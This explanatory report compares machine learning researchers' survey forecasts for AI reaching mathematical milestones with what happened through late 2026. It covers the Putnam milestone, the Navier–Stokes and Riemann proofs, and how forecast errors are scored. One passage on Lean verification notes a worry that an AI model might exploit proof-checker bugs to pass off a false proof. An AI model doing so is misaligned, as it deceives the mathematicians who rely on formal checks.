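# What machine learning researchers forecast for AI in mathematics, and what happened

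## The surveys and how their forecast dates were calculated

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, asks published machine learning researchers how they expect AI to develop. AI Impacts ran it with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Much of the questionnaire asks respondents when they expect AI to be able to do specific tasks, called milestones, each described in a sentence or two. Three of the milestones are mathematical, and the others include tasks as varied as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at poker.

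The table shows the date by which respondents, taken together, gave each mathematical milestone a 50% chance of being reached. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the figures from the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the figures from the 2023 survey.

| Milestone | What AI must do | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
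|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam milestone | Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for young mathematicians | 2050 (33.8 years) | 2033 or earlier (within 10 years) |
| Theorem milestone | Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2059 (43.4 years) | 2045 (22 years) |
| Open-problem milestone | Solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, without more human input | Not asked | 2050 (27 years) |

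Each of these dates is a point on a curve that the survey teams computed from many people's answers to differently worded questions. The teams' choices in that computation can move a date by years.

### Who answered

In 2016 the team wrote to everyone who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Of the 1,634 authors contacted, 352 (21%) responded. For the 2022 survey, the team contacted a random half of the authors who had published at the same conferences in 2021, because it was sharing its address list with another survey. This time 738 people (17%) took part.

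The 2023 survey was much larger and covered researchers who had published at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In a pilot beforehand, the team offered payment to one group of 1,003 researchers and none to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

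The wider pool of respondents in 2023 could have made that year's answers hard to compare with earlier ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked this by comparing respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' even-chance dates for the Putnam and theorem milestones differed by less than a tenth of a year.

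Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019. They invited 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, which limits comparison with the AI Impacts surveys.

The total number of respondents overstates how many people answered each question about mathematics. To keep the survey short, each person saw only four tasks, chosen at random from 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. The 2016 date for the Putnam milestone is therefore based on 45 answers, and the date for the theorem milestone on 31. In 2023, each task received about 250 answers.

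### What "feasible" means

Survey respondents estimate when a task will be feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if at least one of the labs with the most resources would need less than a year to build a system that does it. The later surveys kept this definition. Respondents are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to build one.

The surveys' definition of feasibility matters when comparing a forecast with events. If a lab starts work on a task in January and succeeds in November, the task was already feasible in January by that definition. The day an AI system first does something is therefore the latest possible date of feasibility. The true date may be up to a year earlier, or earlier still if no lab was trying. A forecast date that falls 20 years after the achievement may then have been 21 years too late.

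Under the definition, a system that matched the best Putnam entrants would meet the milestone even if its makers never released it and nobody had a use for it. The only limit on price is what a very rich lab could afford.

### From three answers to a date

For each task, a respondent gives three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. For example, someone might give the theorem milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. The team then fits a curve to these three points to estimate that person's probability for any year.

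The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero probability today and climb towards 100%. Two parameters fix it: a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$. For each person the team picks the values that minimise the squared distance between the stated probabilities $p_j$ and the curve's probabilities at the same times $t_j$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_j - F(t_j; k, \theta)\right)^2$$

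The aggregate forecast is then the plain average of all $N$ people's curves, year by year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The 50% year is the year in which this average reaches one half. The 2017 paper lists the results under the heading "median". AI Impacts explains that the word refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve, not the middle answer among the respondents.

A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly, but generally not three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) found very poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The least-squares rule tends to match two of the points closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. When Adamczewski replaced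 the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed, so the poor fits misrepresent individual forecasts but have little effect on the published dates.

Averaging the curves has larger effects, which an example with three invented respondents can show. A expects an even chance that AI will be able to do some task within 10 years, B within 20 and C within 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person's forecast follows a gamma curve with shape 1, so the probability after $t$ years is $1 - 2^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is the number of years in which that person expects an even chance.

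| Probability that the task is feasible within | 10 years | 20 years | 23 years | 29 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (even chance at 10 years) | 50% | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| B (even chance at 20 years) | 29% | 50% | 55% | 63% |
| C (even chance at 100 years) | 7% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| Average of A, B and C | 29% | 46% | 50% | 56% |
| Average if C answers "never" | 26% | 42% | 45% | 50% |

The median answer is B's, 20 years, but the averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until 23 years. The median would be the same whether C had said 30 years or 3,000, but the average includes C's low probability at every date, so it reaches 50% only when A's and B's probabilities are high enough to offset C's.

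If C instead answers "never", the median is still 20 years, but the 50% year moves out to 29. Some real respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". The team entered such answers as 100,000,000 years in 2023, and as the highest number any other respondent had given in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 results did not depend on the exact size of the number, which makes sense because a curve that stays at zero for the next few centuries adds nothing to the average in that time, however late it rises. The share of respondents who say "never" does affect the results. If a third say it, the average cannot climb above 67% in those centuries, and if more than half do, there is no meaningful 50% year.

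Averaging can also make a date earlier. If three people see an even chance at 5, 50 and 60 years, the median is 50 years, but the average of their probability curves passes 50% after about 24 years, because the person who said 5 years is almost certain by then. Something like this happened with the theorem milestone in the 2016 survey, where respondents asked for the number of years until an even chance gave a median of 50, and the aggregate forecast was 43.4 years.

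Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because years have no upper limit and a few very large answers would dominate the average. In Adamczewski's tables for the 2023 question about human-level AI, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. He would rather take the median of the curves than their mean, but his confidence that this is an improvement is "very low". For human-level AI, the two methods give nearly the same 50% year and differ more at the early and late ends of the curve.

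### Two ways of asking

The three pairs of numbers come from one of two question forms. The survey teams randomly assigned half of the respondents to each form. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

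In all three surveys, the fixed-years questions produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities questions, even though the two are logically equivalent, since both ask for points on the same curve.

The clearest figures are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' term for human-level AI. HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". This definition includes cost, unlike the test for single tasks. Respondents were asked to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

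In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The raw answers, before any curve fitting, show the same split. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent who had to name a time for a 50% chance said 20 years, while the median respondent who had to give a probability for 20 years said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. (The HLMI question names 40 years where the others name 50. This was a typing error in 2016, and the later surveys kept it so that their results would stay comparable.)

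The teams combine the two groups with equal weight, which for HLMI in 2023 gave 24 years, or 2047. The 2016 survey gave 2061 and the 2022 survey gave 2060. Grace and colleagues say in the 2024 preprint that they do not know which framing is more accurate, and equal weighting avoids choosing between them. The mathematical dates in the table at the start combine the framings in the same way. For the theorem milestone in 2016, an even split would have put about 15 people in each group.

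### Who did not answer

Roughly four in five invited researchers did not take part in 2016, and an even larger share did not in the later rounds. If those who answered hold different views from those who did not, the combined forecasts do not represent the invited researchers as a whole. A survey about the future of AI could attract people with strong opinions about it, so the teams kept their invitations vague. The 2023 emails did link to the earlier surveys, though, so recipients could have found out the topic.

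For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with 399 randomly chosen researchers who had not replied, and called the differences small. That is fair for region but less so for seniority and citations. Respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 for the others, and had fewer citations, about 2,700 on average against 4,500. Neither seniority nor citations predicted the HLMI date a respondent gave, so this imbalance probably had little effect on the forecast.

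The 2023 comparison of 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents showed larger gaps. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Of these gaps, the regional one affects the forecast dates, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. But a rough reweighting to correct for the lower response rate in Asia would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier.

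As for strong opinions, only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues report no evidence of strong participation bias. Their checks could cover only traits visible in public records and what respondents said about themselves, and the tests against forecast dates concerned HLMI. Nobody has shown whether the few dozen people who were assigned a mathematical task in 2016 were typical of their field on that subject.

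## Matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Entrants sit two three-hour sessions on a Saturday in December, with six problems in each. Every problem requires a proof and is worth 10 points, so the maximum score is 120. Graders give little credit for incomplete arguments, so the median score in many years is 0, 1 or 2 points, and the winners rarely get full marks. The top score in 2024 was 90.

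AI Impacts asked respondents when AI would be able to "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". The only further detail was that the contest's problems have known solutions but are difficult for the best young mathematicians. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording.

To match the best entrants, a system would have to score in the range of the five highest scorers, whom the organisers honour each year as Putnam Fellows. That range changes with the difficulty of the problems, so the fair comparison is with people who sat the same exam.

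The wording leaves several conditions open:

- **Time.** Entrants have six hours. A computer can work on thousands of attempts at once, so six hours on the clock limits it much less than it limits a person.
- **Computing budget.** Under the surveys' definition of feasibility, even a very expensive run counts.
- **Form of proof.** Entrants write in ordinary mathematical language. Some AI systems write in a formal language such as Lean instead, and a program then checks every step. Somebody must first translate the problem into Lean, and where a problem asks for a number or a formula, the translation can give the answer away.
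- **Grader.** The question does not say whether the contest's own graders must mark the work.
- **Age of the problems.** Solutions to past papers are on the internet, where a model may have met them in training. Only a new paper rules this out.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2023

In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 33.8 years, or by about 2050. Only the theorem milestone had a later date among the survey's 32 tasks. The forecast for a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres was 11.8 years, 22 years sooner than the Putnam forecast.

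The 45 people whose forecasts produced the Putnam date disagreed widely. Eighteen of them estimated how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of matching the best entrants. A quarter of these answered about 11 years or less, another quarter answered 65 years or more, and the longest answer was 1,000 years. The other 27 estimated the probability that AI would do it within a given number of years. For ten years, their median was 5% but their mean was 17%, because a few people gave very high figures, including one of 100%.

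These details come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed the 2016 answers alongside those from the team's own survey in late 2019. Another 45 people answered the Putnam question in that survey, and they predicted far earlier dates.

| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Median years until a 50% chance | 35 | 12.5 |
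| Median years until a 90% chance | 55 | 20 |
| Median probability within 1 year | Not asked | 5% |
| Median probability within 5 years | Not asked | 20% |
| Median probability within 10 years | 5% | 50% |
| Median probability within 20 years | 20% | Not asked |
| Median probability within 50 years | 50% | Not asked |
| 50% year, averaging people's curves | 2050 | 2032 |
| 50% year, taking median curve parameters | 2060 | 2031 |

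The last two rows use the same answers and differ only in how Zhang and colleagues combined them. The first follows the 2016 team's method. For the second, they drew a single curve from the medians of respondents' shape and scale parameters. They preferred the second method because it is less sensitive to extreme answers and earlier research had found it more accurate. It hardly affects the 2019 date but puts the 2016 date ten years later.

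With either method, the Putnam date moved earlier by more than the date for any other task included in both surveys. Differences in the questions could explain part of the shift. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016, and for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019. Ten years was therefore the shortest period in 2016 and the longest in 2019, which may have encouraged higher probabilities in 2019. But respondents who were asked for a number of years were given the same three probabilities in both surveys, and their median estimate of the time until a 50% chance still fell from 35 years to 12.5.

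The 2019 survey also set a harder test, since it asked when somebody would have achieved the task and made it public, rather than when a lab could do it. That should make the forecast dates later, so the wording of the task cannot explain why they were earlier.

The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the shift. In one of Zhang and colleagues' significance tests, the difference between the two Putnam curves had a p-value of 0.012, which would be significant for a single comparison but not after correcting for the 18 tasks they compared.

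Two people answered the Putnam question in both years. One put a 50% chance of success 200 years away in 2016 and five years away in 2019. The other put the chance of success within ten years at zero in 2016 and 10% in 2019. Two people are too few to represent the field, but the first person's answers show how much a respondent's forecast could change in three years.

Grace and colleagues plot the 50% years from the 2022 and 2023 surveys on charts without printing the numbers, so the dates here are ranges. In the 2023 survey, the date for the Putnam milestone is within ten years, so no later than 2033. It is probably near the end of that range, because the chart appears to list tasks in order of date, and the Putnam milestone is 30th of the 33 tasks expected within ten years. The robot race is next on the chart. Seven years earlier, respondents had expected the race milestone to be reached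 more than two decades before the Putnam one.

On a chart whose scale ends before 2040, the forecast date for the Putnam milestone was earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. It was the third-largest move earlier among the tasks on the chart. However, the evidence for a real change of opinion is weak. Among respondents who gave a number of years, the average estimate of the time until AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone fell by 2.9 years. This is a trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme answers, and its 95% confidence interval ran from an increase of 4.9 years to a decrease of 10.8 years.

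### Results on the Olympiad and the Putnam

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of the 2016 forecasts, listed the Putnam milestone as not yet achieved. The first strong results on contest proofs came at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students attempt six problems worth 42 points in total.

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had nine hours for all six.

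A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limits. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Some students earned full marks, so neither system would have met a milestone that required matching the best entrants.

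In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, with eleven complete solutions and minor errors in the twelfth. The best human entrant had scored 90. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. For each problem it produced many candidate proofs, looked for errors in them, and rewrote the most promising ones over several rounds. This took a great deal of computing, and DeepSeek did not hold the model to the contest's six hours. The score came from DeepSeek's own evaluation, not from the contest's graders. The 2024 problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions to some of them, though it would still have beaten the best human if that had added fewer than 28 points.

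AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, proved all twelve of the new problems from the December 2025 contest in Lean, though not all within the contest's six hours. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 proved eleven in nine hours, also in Lean. A program checks Lean proofs, so these results do not depend on a grader's judgement, provided that the Lean versions of the problems match the originals. Solving all twelve problems earns the maximum score of 120, so no entrant could have scored higher than AxiomProver.

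PutnamBench, a benchmark released in 2024, consists of several hundred problems from past Putnam papers, written in Lean and other formal languages. The first systems to attempt it solved only a handful, and by December 2025 Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 88%. These results are a useful measure of progress, but they cannot establish when AI matched the best entrants. The problems span decades of contests, their solutions are public, and a percentage across all of them does not show how a system would have ranked in any one year.

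### When AI reached the milestone, and how far off the forecasts were

Under a lenient reading of this milestone, AI has to outscore the best human entrant on at least one Putnam exam, with as much time and computing as it needs. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this by November 2025. Under a stricter reading, the system also cannot have seen the problems before, and the correctness of its proofs cannot depend on the developer's own grading. AxiomProver met those conditions a few weeks later, in December 2025.

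Whether the six-hour limit should apply is harder to settle. DeepSeekMath-V2 and AxiomProver ran for as long as they needed, and Seed-Prover 1.5 exceeded the limit by three hours. Requiring contest conditions would move the milestone to a later date, and each year of delay would reduce the errors below by a year. The 2026 contest, on 5 December, is too late to change the date under either of the other readings.

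The table measures each forecast against December 2025.

| Survey | 50% year | How much later than December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaging people's curves | 2050 | 24 years |
| 2016, taking median curve parameters | 2060 | 34 years |
| 2019, either method | 2031 or 2032 | 5 or 6 years |
| 2022 | Before 2040 | Less than 14 years |
| 2023 | 2033 or earlier | 8 years or less |

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys asked when the feat would be feasible, so their true errors may be a year or more larger. The 2019 figures don't need this adjustment because that survey asked when the feat would be publicly achieved.

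The 24-year figure is fairer for 2016 because it uses the method the survey team chose and published. The averaged 2016 curve still allowed for an early date, reaching a 25% probability in 2029, about four years after the event. The 2019 curves reached 25% in 2026, within months of the event.

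## Proving publishable theorems and solving long-standing open problems

Putnam problems have known solutions. For the other two mathematical milestones, an AI system has to prove things that nobody has proved before.

The theorem milestone is to "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", so one famous proof is not enough. The full description in the AI Impacts questionnaire adds that this includes "generating the theorems to prove". The theorems must meet the standards of top journals in the year the respondent answered, so the milestone gets no harder if journals become more selective because AI has made proofs easier to produce.

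Grace and colleagues added the open-problem milestone in 2023. The system receives "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and only has to "solve one without more input from humans". The description gives two example sources, the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000) and a collection called *Unsolved Problems on Mathematics for the 21st Century*.

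### The forecasts

According to medians published by AI Impacts, respondents in 2016 who gave probabilities put the chance of AI reaching the theorem milestone at 5% within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 40% within 50 years. Those who gave numbers of years put a 10% chance at 10 years, a 50% chance at 50 years and a 90% chance at 90 years. The two groups nearly agreed about 2066, giving chances of 40% and 50%.

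The median wait for a 10% chance was 10 years for the theorem milestone but 15 for the Putnam milestone, even though the Putnam milestone looks much easier. Each median comes from so few people that the difference may be random.

In the 2023 survey, the theorem milestone (2045) and the open-problem milestone (2050) had the latest forecast dates of the 39 tasks. Researching and writing a good machine learning paper came next, at 19 years away. The 2022 forecast for the theorem milestone, like the one for the Putnam milestone, appears only as a point on a chart.

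Respondents thus expected AI to prove top-journal theorems routinely about five years before it solved a single famous problem. Famous problems fell first.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, after hearing a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI researchers began an experiment that closely resembled the surveys' open-problem task. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they gave a new internal model all the Millennium problems that were still open and a few other important ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

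About 88 hours later the system had resolved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out smoothly in three dimensions can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The system proved that it can if a suitable smooth force acts on it. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, two of which require a proof that the flow stays smooth and two a proof that it can break down. OpenAI's result proves both breakdown versions, so it counts as a solution. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

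A group of about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, found the proof. OpenAI told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison estimated that the text generated across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's). A well-funded lab can afford that, so the cost does not count against the milestone.

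It is less clear whether the system worked "without more input from humans". OpenAI's researchers gave the different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. They also gave agents some easier questions, and nearly 100 agents unexpectedly settled one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

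A literal reading of the milestone excludes this run. But OpenAI reports that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so people mainly managed the work by deciding where to put effort and when to share findings. Respondents were forecasting when the milestone would be feasible, and a lab that had done this once could very probably automate the management within a year. The milestone therefore looks feasible by September 2026, even though the run was not hands-off.

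Human ideas may also have reached the model by another route. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted the pair and learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes, so a leak might have supplied part of the method but not the finished proof.

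Some earlier results could support an earlier date. Smithsonian Magazine mentions two from the same year: an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The Erdős problem, at 80 years old, is certainly long-standing. Whether it belongs beside the Millennium problems is open to judgment, because the description gives examples of suitable problems but no rule for choosing them. Navier–Stokes clearly qualifies, since the description shown to respondents named the Millennium problems.

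### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem and open since 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

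Alpöge chose the problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter issue that summarises the press coverage, describes months of expert-guided work with Claude. This proof fails the condition about human input much more clearly than the Navier–Stokes one does, because a leading mathematician took part throughout and the milestone is about what a system can do once its users stop guiding it.

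The proof is nevertheless a good example of how mathematicians can trust an argument that nobody has read in full. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- The formal statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
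- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Volunteers isolated the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it, and so did several independent checkers.

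The last of these checks guards against bugs in proof checkers, which became a more pressing problem in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit one to pass off a false proof, though Breitner had not seen a model try this unless somebody had asked it to. Breitner wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. That checker has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

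### December 2026, and the problems that remain

Another two famous problems were solved in early December. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space where lengths and angles make sense) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The paper constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

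Two days later OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing shapes that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. In December 2026, GeekRadar reported a Lean proof of the main theorem. The original Poincaré conjecture, the Millennium problem that Grigori Perelman solved in 2002 and 2003, is a different question.

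Both December problems are old and central enough to belong on the kind of list the survey describes, though neither is a Millennium problem. If nobody guided the models between setting the problem and receiving the argument, either result would satisfy even the literal wording of the open-problem milestone.

After Perelman's proof and the two from 2026, four Millennium problems remain at least partly open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. The milestone requires a solution to only one of the seven.

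### Theorems as routine work

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann theorems far exceed the usual standard of a top journal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the Navier–Stokes proof, if it held up, was by far the most important an AI model had found up to then. A journal could not print the Riemann proof as it stands, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the milestone only requires theorems to be publishable, and waiting for journals to accept them would mostly measure how long referees take.

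The best evidence of routine success is *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count by the LessWrong user djbinder (December 2026). Of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers, 32 were solved within six months. That is more than one a week, and more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The count covers a wave of AI results but doesn't measure how much people helped with each one.

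Evidence of autonomy comes from a different set of results, the 377 that OpenAI released in October 2026. Most of them came from a single prompt, as Torres notes, so the person typing it contributed little beyond the question. The results surely vary in importance, and nobody can say in advance how many a top journal would accept, but even one in ten would be more than 30 papers.

About half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution by late November, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a November 2026 article in Quanta. This is weaker evidence for the milestone because a disclosure can cover anything from a complete proof to help with a calculation.

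### Choosing which theorems to prove

These results provide little evidence about whether AI can generate its own theorems. People posed every famous open problem, and an AI that is given a problem in its prompt doesn't have to choose what to prove.

One suggestive case came in August 2026, when Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but proved a different result, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude then offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and Claude and a third employee produced a Lean version. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers.

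Nobody had asked Claude for that theorem, so in a sense Claude generated it. But people had chosen the subject, and one theorem produced as a byproduct does not show that Claude generates theorems routinely.

This condition makes the milestone harder to meet, because top journals turn away many correct papers whose theorems the editors do not find important enough. A system that can prove hard theorems could presumably write down thousands of candidate statements and prove the ones it can, but to choose which to submit, it would also need a good sense of what mathematicians will find important.

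A direct test would be to ask a system many times for a paper fit for a leading journal, without giving it a problem, and have referees judge the papers without knowing where they came from. None of the 2026 results above came from a test like this. A lab might be able to build such a system but not have tried, in which case the task would still count as feasible.

### Proofs and understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

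The Riemann proof, released two months later, is an example of what they meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities had "full confidence" in it within a day, but mathematicians still have to work out and explain its ideas.

The declaration is persuasive about what mathematics is for, but it does not change the dates here, because both milestones are about proofs. Respondents forecast when AI would prove publishable theorems or solve a listed problem, and neither requires anybody to understand the argument afterwards. The declaration is more useful as a warning about labels, because an AI system could meet the theorem milestone in full and still leave mathematicians with plenty to do. One figure in the 2016 paper shortens that milestone to "math research", though AI Impacts itself cautions that this is a narrow task and that the whole occupation of "math researcher" should come later.

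### When AI reached the milestones, and how far off the forecasts were

AI reached the open-problem milestone in September 2026, with the Navier–Stokes proof. This date depends on the argument that a lab could have automated the guidance OpenAI's researchers gave. If the milestone requires a run without any guidance, the invariant subspace result could count instead, provided that nobody steered the model. That would move the date by only three months.

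The theorem milestone is still unresolved as of 5 December 2026. AI had very probably met the conditions on routine success, autonomy and quality by October, but no one had shown that it routinely chose its own theorems. The table gives the errors with and without that last condition.

| Milestone | Date reached | Error of the 2016 forecast | Error of the 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-problem milestone | September 2026 | Not asked | 24 years too late |
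| Theorem milestone, if people may choose the theorems | October 2026 | 33 years too late | 19 years too late |
| Theorem milestone in full | Not shown by 5 December 2026 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

As with the Putnam milestone, the true errors may be a year or so larger. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous problem, and it took just under three. Their date of 2045 for the full theorem milestone could still be right, but only if AI remains unable to choose good theorems for another 19 years.

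## What the errors show about the researchers' forecasts

### Scoring a probability

The usual way to mark a forecast given as a probability is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% for everything always scores 0.25.

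In 2016, respondents asked for a probability gave AI a median 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years. AI did so after nine and a half years, which gives the median forecast a Brier score of $(0.05 - 1)^2 = 0.90$, where 0 is perfect. The mean forecast of 17% scores 0.69, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Respondents also gave the theorem milestone a 5% chance within ten years, a period that ended in June 2026. The forecast scores an almost perfect 0.0025 if AI first met the milestone's conditions (apart from choosing the theorems) in October 2026, but 0.90 if a lab could have met them by June.

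One bad score does not refute a 5% forecast. Someone who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. If the probabilities are accurate, the average score over many such forecasts is about 0.05, even though one in twenty scores 0.90. Still, when an event happens, that is evidence for a forecast of 50% over a forecast of 5%, by a factor of ten.

The three mathematical milestones also aren't independent tests of the forecasts, because the same advances in language models helped with all three. Suppose forecasters had given each milestone a 5% chance by some date, and AI had reached all three. If the milestones were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 8,000, and the forecasts would look very poor. If the milestones always arrived together, the chance would be 1 in 20, and the true figure is probably much closer to that.

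### Speed or order

The other tasks in the 2016 survey help show whether respondents misjudged the overall speed of progress or which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table compares some of those judgments with the dates from Grace and colleagues.

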